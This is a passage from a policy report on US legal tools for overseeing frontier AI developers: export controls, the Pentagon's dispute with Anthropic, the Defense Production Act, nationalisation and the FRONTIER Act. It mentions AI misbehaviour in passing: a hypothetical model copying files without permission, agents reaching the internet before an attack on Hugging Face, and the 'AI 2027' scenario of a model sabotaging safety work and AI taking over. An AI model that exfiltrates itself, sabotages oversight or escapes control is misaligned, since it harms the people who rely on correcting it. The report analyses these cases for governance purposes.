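The bureau's past practice supports Anthropic. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it issued opinions that remote use of cloud software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over such access. Many lawyers take the bill as a sign that the bureau doesn't yet have that power, but this is only modest evidence, because legislators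 sometimes write bills to remove doubt about a power that may already exist.

The risk of distillation is also not enough to justify the order. Distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so the risk could justify limits on bulk use or checks on suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to block ordinary use, such as a lawyer in Toronto asking about a contract.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument, based on the models' answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If a model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released it to the person who asked. This argument avoids the question of whether access to a model is a release, but it supports controls only on dangerous answers. A ban on all answers would make sense only if Anthropic's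 filters were too weak to catch the dangerous ones, which was the fact in dispute. Lutnick also restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that they would help anyone build.

The choice of section 744.22 is a separate problem because the section concerns the military-intelligence agencies of particular countries, yet Lutnick used it to restrict everyone from every country. The risk of a hidden buyer may justify a broad restriction, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

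Congress also barred the commerce secretary from using section 4817 to control technology covered by a provision of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that protects "informational materials," such as books and films. Harvard Law Review treats this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack, yet it applies to section 4817, one of the two powers that Lutnick cited. No court has decided whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

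Rozenshtein thought the government had a "facially plausible" legal framework, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Judging by the letter's text, the government seems to have a strong case for controlling the weights and an arguable one for controlling some answers. Its case for cutting off every foreign customer, as the letter demanded, is weak.

### Who can take such an order to court

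Someone harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge may cancel the decision if it was arbitrary or skipped a required procedure. The Export Control Reform Act largely prevents such suits. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts the act's functions from the ordinary rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions, with narrow exceptions that include some penalty proceedings. The 1979 law that the act replaced contained the same exclusion.

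Courts can still decide whether officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave them. Under the 1979 law, the company Micei International challenged export sanctions directly in a federal appeals court. In 2010 that court ruled that the case belonged in a district court and sent it there.

But a claim that an agency exceeded its powers rarely succeeds unless it is brought under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass. The judge would ask whether Commerce had clearly overstepped the statute, and would have little reason to examine the quality of the evidence about Fable 5. Anthropic's main complaint, that the evidence was thin, was therefore the hardest to bring to court.

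Anthropic, the obvious plaintiff, negotiated instead of suing. It was preparing to go public and was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

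MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform." That description seems overstated, since the model had been on sale for three days. Still, a customer that has lost access can point to a concrete injury, which federal courts require to hear a case.

Legion argued that neither the Export Control Reform Act nor the International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorised the order, and cited the protection for informational materials. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Congress had never clearly authorised Commerce to switch off an AI service. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking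 down Trump's emergency tariffs, according to Rasser.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling on Legion's arguments has become public. The withdrawal left no order for a judge to cancel, so the case was probably moot unless Legion could show a real prospect of another one. Commerce can end a short restriction before a court rules on its legality, then use the same legal theory for a later order.

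### What officials told Congress

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public-comment process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that step.

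Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for an is-informed letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications, so Commerce could cut off every foreign user on its own but would have had to involve those departments to restore any user's access through a licence.

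Kessler's answer fits section 744.22, which lets the bureau act by individual notice. It is less convincing for section 4817, because Congress required an interagency process to identify the technologies it covers.

Members also asked about Amazon's role. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. The government could have answered many of its critics by publishing even a short unclassified version of CAISI's work.

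Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409. Kessler thus came close to conceding critics' allegation that the voluntary framework is backed by a threat.

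### Speed against cost and missing reasons

Commerce got both models offline the evening it sent the letter. No European or Californian authority has yet done anything comparable to a frontier model. That speed could matter a great deal. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the weakness allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon," and if he was right, a few weeks of hearings would have given attackers that long to exploit it. The order also gave Anthropic a strong reason to improve its safeguards, which it did in under three weeks.

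Whether the order prevented any harm depends on what attackers could already do with other models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts restricting a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already get with restricting any model that has a dangerous ability. Anthropic argued for the first approach, claiming that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could match what the testers had shown. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Hoefer also sees merit in the second approach, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may come too late.

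Either approach can be reasonable, but Lutnick did not say which one he was using. He cited a broad risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence and gave no facts to support it. Other developers therefore could not tell whether their own models would face a similar order. They also could not tell what Anthropic had changed to satisfy him, because his later letters referred only to "appropriate safeguards" and "steps."

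The order mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. CEPA pointed out that defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. Rasser expects that unpredictable shutdowns will push foreign customers towards cheaper Chinese models. Eighteen days is too short to show whether many of them switched.

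Much of this damage came from the use of export law. Officials wanted to keep a capability from hostile intelligence services, and export law let them restrict access by nationality, which an online service can't easily check. Rasser proposes a statute with milder options. A developer whose model has a narrow weakness might only have to repair it and monitor use, while a more serious weakness could lead to restricted access. In an emergency, a new agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before issuing a temporary order, then 30 days to give written reasons that a court could review. This process might have spared Fable 5's users a shutdown, but it would also have left the model available for up to three more days if the danger was real.

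In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic argued that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party," according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. That proposal came before the dispute and would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, which is some evidence that the company sincerely supports a government power to block deployments, even though it resisted the first use.

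Export control would be much less useful against a fault that appears in training. If a model started copying files without permission during a training run in California, Commerce might be able to keep foreign employees away from its weights, but it could not use this power to make the American staff stop the run. Export law also would not require the developer to tell the department about the fault. In June, officials heard about Fable 5's weakness because Amazon chose to tell them.

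## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the power to compel a company

In February 2026, four months before the export-control order, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Officials threatened to blacklist the company and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the President make companies put government contracts first. They were threatening to use formal powers to remove limits that the developer considered safeguards, whereas supporters of such powers usually imagine officials using them to impose safeguards on a reluctant developer.

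### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

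That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

According to the court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon held that the military, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools are safe to do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, stated that Anthropic had suggested officers could phone the company for permission to go beyond one of the limits, which a commander would understandably dislike. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military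 operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

### The ultimatum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the government needed a supplier that the first would exclude as a danger.

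Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would bar contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing advertisements.

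Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo of 2 March, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of 2026 revenue if all the measures took full effect.

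### What the designation laws allow and require

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, which differ in ways that turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 bill about sabotage of military technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, for instance to deny its use |
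| Main safeguard | A written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, with an explanation to Congress | Notice to the company and a chance to reply, which officials may postpone in an urgent case |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

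The 2018 law gives a company 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists other concessions, including that a contractor could keep using Claude for its other customers, and that the section 3252 designation would not stop it from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. Customers who read only Hegseth's post would have thought the ban went much further.

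### Two courts on retaliation and fair procedure

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She read section 3252 as applying to covert sabotage, not to a supplier that openly insists on a contract term.

The Pentagon's whole case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version before using it, and that many other technology suppliers pose the same risk.

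She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk Anthropic posed had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement.

Lin also thought the procedure was unfair. Because there was no emergency, the Fifth Amendment required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before punishing it. Hegseth never told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The Pentagon's own rules also called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from another company.

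The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the exclusion in a 2–1 vote.

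According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company can "manipulate" its product without any bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, but this didn't help its case because the military will need new versions and Anthropic decides how to train them.

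Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not in retaliation for its views on regulation. He also did not think the late notice had made a difference. Anthropic received the Pentagon's evidence on 19 March and replied to it, and Hegseth turned down its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", which suggests deliberate deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

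The difference between the statutes explains part of the disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But that difference does not explain why the two courts saw different motives in the same events. The evidence of retaliation is strong for the public announcements, which went far beyond what a buyer needs to do to change suppliers. It is weaker for the exclusion that survived, since a buyer can reasonably refuse a seller that rejects a term the buyer considers essential. Still, Henderson's warning should worry other developers, because the majority's rule lets officials treat an openly stated safety limit as a security risk.

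The exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is on hold until the Washington case ends (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

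A designation is a poor tool for dealing with a fault in training because it does not require the developer to tell officials anything and cannot stop a training run. It works by taking away customers, so it has little force against a developer that sells nothing to the government or its contractors.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to make sure factories could supply the military. Two of its powers matter most for AI.

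Section 101 lets the President require a company to accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for a month of a developer's computing power, the developer would have to make its other customers wait. Under Section 707, the developer would not owe those customers damages for the delay. A manager who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The prison term is the more serious threat to executives, since a frontier developer could easily pay the fine.

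Section 705 lets the President collect information needed to administer the act. It gives officials broader powers to gather information than California has under SB 53. They can demand reports, issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony.

Most of the act is temporary. In 2018 Congress renewed it until 30 September 2025, so any later order depends on a further extension. AI oversight built on the act could therefore lapse because of an unrelated dispute in Congress.

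### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden used the information power in Executive Order 14110. The order applied to companies developing, or planning to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which later became the threshold in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, how they protected those runs and the resulting weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' size and location.

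In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report each quarter any covered training they planned for the next six months. Officials would then send questions, and the companies would have 30 days to answer. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never finished the rule.

The rule would have given officials advance notice of large training runs, which no federal body is now entitled to. It would have been less useful once a run went wrong. In the earlier example of a model copying files without permission, officials would have known about the run, but the proposal did not require the company to report the fault at once. They might have learned of it months later, and only if they asked the right question. Still, they could have asked about unreleased models, which California's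 transparency reports leave out.

A future president could bring the duty back with another order, but would face the still untested objection that the act is only for boosting production.

### Whether the act could make a company retrain a model

No court has decided whether Hegseth could have used the priority power to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits.

The government would have a strong legal case if it ordered a model the developer already sells, on the usual terms. Its power to remove the contract's limits is more doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Anthropic could argue that its two limits were regular terms, since they had applied to the Pentagon from the beginning. The Pentagon could reply that the phrase refers to things like price and delivery,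 or Commerce could rewrite the rule.

But deleting a clause might not be enough, because Claude's training also affects which requests it refuses. The Pentagon might also want a model with different training. Supporters of a broad reading of the Defense Production Act can point to section 101, which lets the President require anyone he finds "capable" of filling an order to fill it. In 2020 Trump used the act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which carmakers do not normally build.

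The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators with a partner. The same Commerce rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. A developer would also invoke the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and decisions about what a model will write are at least comparable. The government would answer that it was buying a tool and was not concerned with anyone's opinions.

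The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could bind the company but could not force its engineers to stay. If the best engineers resigned or worked half-heartedly, officials might struggle to tell a badly trained model from a good one.

The case for forcing a developer to retrain a model therefore looks weak, though not hopeless in wartime. This also limits what the act could do for safety. Officials could perhaps use a priority order to get a safer version of a model for the government's own use, but the order would not stop the developer from selling the dangerous version to everyone else.

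### Taking over a company

President Truman tried the most extreme step, seizure, in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's authority must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

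Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence since. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president who seized an AI laboratory today without a statute would probably be in one of the two weaker positions. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition some property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. A few seizure laws survive, including one from 1948 that allows the President to take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. That law covers "articles or materials", a phrase that applies more clearly to artillery shells than to software.

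*Youngstown* protects a company's property much better than its sales. Anthropic relied on the case to challenge Trump's instruction that all federal agencies stop using its products. Lin ruled against the government on other grounds, but she rejected this claim because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would still require "just compensation", normally the market value of whatever the government takes. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, more than half the annual US defence budget. Temporary control can also be expensive. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses from its wartime control of a coal mine.

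Restricting a company usually costs the government much less than seizing it. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. By analogy, a law that let officials pause a dangerous training run for a few weeks would probably cost taxpayers little, and the company would keep its staff and its models.

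### The arguments for and against nationalisation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the best-known arguments for state control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the American government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up cannot protect its weights from Chinese intelligence and should not be in charge of a technology that could decide a war. He expected the project to look more like defence contracting than a military takeover of a company.

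State control would also let officials learn of problems inside a laboratory without waiting for an incident report, and they could order their own staff to stop a training run. A single national project would remove the pressure on American companies to release models before one another. These are advantages over every arrangement described so far.

Critics worry about what the government would do with such control. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, concluded that merging the leading efforts would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates this concern. An independent company could refuse to let the military use its model for mass surveillance of Americans and take its case to court, while the head of a state laboratory who refused could be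 fired.

Nationalisation might not slow the race either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that an American crash programme would alarm China and invite sabotage. A government that owned the leading laboratory would also have to judge its own safety record, with fewer rivals or outside customers to notice a problem. Full nationalisation looks hard to justify while the government still lacks milder powers, such as a right to receive incident reports promptly or a clear legal way to pause a training run.

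### Federal shareholdings

Part-ownership is a milder option, and the Trump administration has used it in other industries. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It got no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar stake in a frontier developer would give taxpayers some of the profit but would not help officials learn of a fault in training.

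The government could instead negotiate for control without much ownership. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could give the government the right to see safety findings and to veto a release. But if the government also held ordinary shares, it would profit from a quick launch, which would give it a reason to overlook bad safety findings.

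### The oversight committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines government officials taking part in decisions at the leading AI company, OpenBrain. The company uses a model called Agent-4 to do most of its research. Its safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. For example, the model does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been putting some of its effort into sabotage.

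An employee leaks their memo to *The New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an oversight committee that includes both government officials and the company's leaders. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one version of the story, it accepts quick fixes and keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down, brings in outside experts and returns to models that people can understand more easily.

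The design is attractive because officials see the same evidence as the executives while there is still time to act, and they share in the decision. But they gain this role only because somebody leaked a memo. Nothing in the scenario had previously obliged OpenBrain to tell them. The committee has the same evidence in both versions of the scenario, yet reaches opposite decisions. Its members fear losing to China, and the executives among them have a company to protect, so knowing about the danger is not enough to make them stop.

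Even the better ending of the fictional scenario "AI 2027" leaves a small committee in control of the most powerful technology in the world. The President also uses the Defense Production Act to move computing power from rival companies to OpenBrain, the scenario's leading AI developer. That is a much bolder use of the act than anything Hegseth threatened. A real committee would need a statute defining its powers, members with no stake in the company, and a duty to report to Congress.

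## Bills in Congress for mandatory federal oversight

No federal statute clearly lets American officials pause a dangerous training run. The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would give that power to the secretary of commerce. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The lead sponsors, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had played a part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they had already circulated a draft in June.

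In early September the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. None of the bills described here had become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations and adds duties as a company grows. The revenue and spending figures below are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

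| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has begun training a model above the threshold | Report critical safety incidents; publish a transparency report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Register with the Commerce Department; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
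| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a verifier that the government has licensed |

A large developer must have a current registration to develop or operate a frontier model, but once it files the form and pays the fee, it needs no one's approval to train or release a model.

Because the upper tiers require both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $3 billion on research but sold nothing would not be subject to the framework, audit or licensed verifier requirements. Such a laboratory might also keep its most capable models to itself.

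A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That would protect smaller companies from gradual expansion of the law. But if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

### Incident reports within 72 hours

The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents is similar to California's, except that theft of a model's weights and loss of control would count even if nobody had been hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. This wording makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

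The bill does not define "loss of control", but agents that reach the internet without permission seem to fit the term. Unlike the clause on deceiving the developer, the loss-of-control clause has no exception for tests. If OpenAI's on-call staff had learned enough to trigger the reporting requirement when they traced the agents' message board on 27 June, the company's report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

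The earlier example of a model copying files during a training run is a harder case. The company could argue that one unauthorised copy is not a loss of control, and the bill lets the company make that judgment at first. The bill also keeps SB 53's definition of a frontier model, so the company might not have to report a fault that occurs early in a run.

Reports would go to the under secretary, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Each day of a violation would count separately and carry a fine of up to $1 million, so a report 30 days late could lead to fines of up to $30 million. Unlike SB 53, the bill would allow fines against developers in every tier.

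The under secretary could order a special assessment after an incident at a very large developer. California's emergency services office cannot order anything comparable in response to the reports it receives.

### Licensed verifiers

A very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time so that executives could not soften them first. It would have a right to unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to disclose any important limits on its work. METR had much weaker terms when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine.

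The verifier applies a permissive standard. It accepts a company's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a hypothetical model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $100 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $150 billion. Many people would refuse to take that risk for that benefit, and the bill does not explain how to estimate the expected loss or the expected benefits.

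The bill also would not directly fine a company for rejecting the verifier's advice. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on it. The response and the opinion would then go to the under secretary. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The developer still chooses its verifier, which creates the same pressure to please the client that METR's Rif Saurous described in California. The bill mainly counters this by revoking the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the company had ignored it. Losing a licence is a serious threat, but a more distant one than losing next year's contract. The bill also makes verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over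 catastrophes, which may encourage qualified organisations to enter the business but removes a reason to be careful.

Some companies thought the June draft already went too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

### The power to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The phrase is broader than it sounds because the bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk and, like SB 53, counts a foreseeable risk of a disaster as a catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be months away.

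The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Normally the company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the secretary could skip that step if the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. Within the first ten days, the company could ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days. The secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate, although an officer chosen by the secretary could conduct the hearing.

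A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making new findings. The company could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The district court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally remain in force during the case. No court could review a provisional order separately, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional.

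A company could therefore spend 45 days under an order before a judge examined the evidence. The export-control order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an order that short under this bill would also have ended before ordinary court review. But Anthropic would have been entitled to see the government's evidence and to learn what it had to do to get the order lifted.

The emergency power would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should discourage improvised orders like the one in June. But it might not have prevented that order, which officials justified by the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. They could cite that risk again and argue that the bill doesn't cover it.

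Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. This broader coverage matters because OpenAI at first missed one version of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

In the Hugging Face case, the bill would have given officials time to act, but they might not have had enough reason to. OpenAI's own on-call staff thought in June that the test could continue. The Commerce Department might have concluded the same from a short incident report, unless its staff had demanded the agents' messages and read them quickly.

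### What would happen to state laws

Congress can override state laws on any subject it has the constitutional power to regulate, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed preemption for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

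The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no expiry date but is narrower than the earlier proposal's. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the earlier proposal would have overridden state rules on AI development generally, whereas this one covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and apply laws that do not single out AI developers.

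Those three subjects are the core of SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers on those subjects. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers existing duties, but "enforce" suggests that the sponsors meant to displace them too. California's proposed 48-hour reporting deadline and mandatory audits would almost certainly be preempted. The state's proposed power to shut down a model might survive because shutdowns are not among the three subjects, though a developer could argue that it conflicts with federal law.

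The timing is also a problem because preemption would begin when the bill became law, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. If courts read the bill as displacing existing state laws, developers could go six months without a working duty to report incidents to anyone in government.

State attorneys general who opted in could sue developers under the federal law, which partly compensates the states. But while a suit by the US attorney general was pending, states could not sue the same company over the same violations, so a weakly pursued federal case could block a state that would have pursued the company harder.

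In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also insisted that the government, not the companies, should set safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would only partly do this, because the under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks but each company would choose its own risk thresholds.

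The case for one national law is strongest for duties like incident reporting, where several forms and deadlines for the same event would waste time in an emergency. It is weaker for safety standards, because states could not correct the mistake if a federal agency set them too low.

### How the other bills compare

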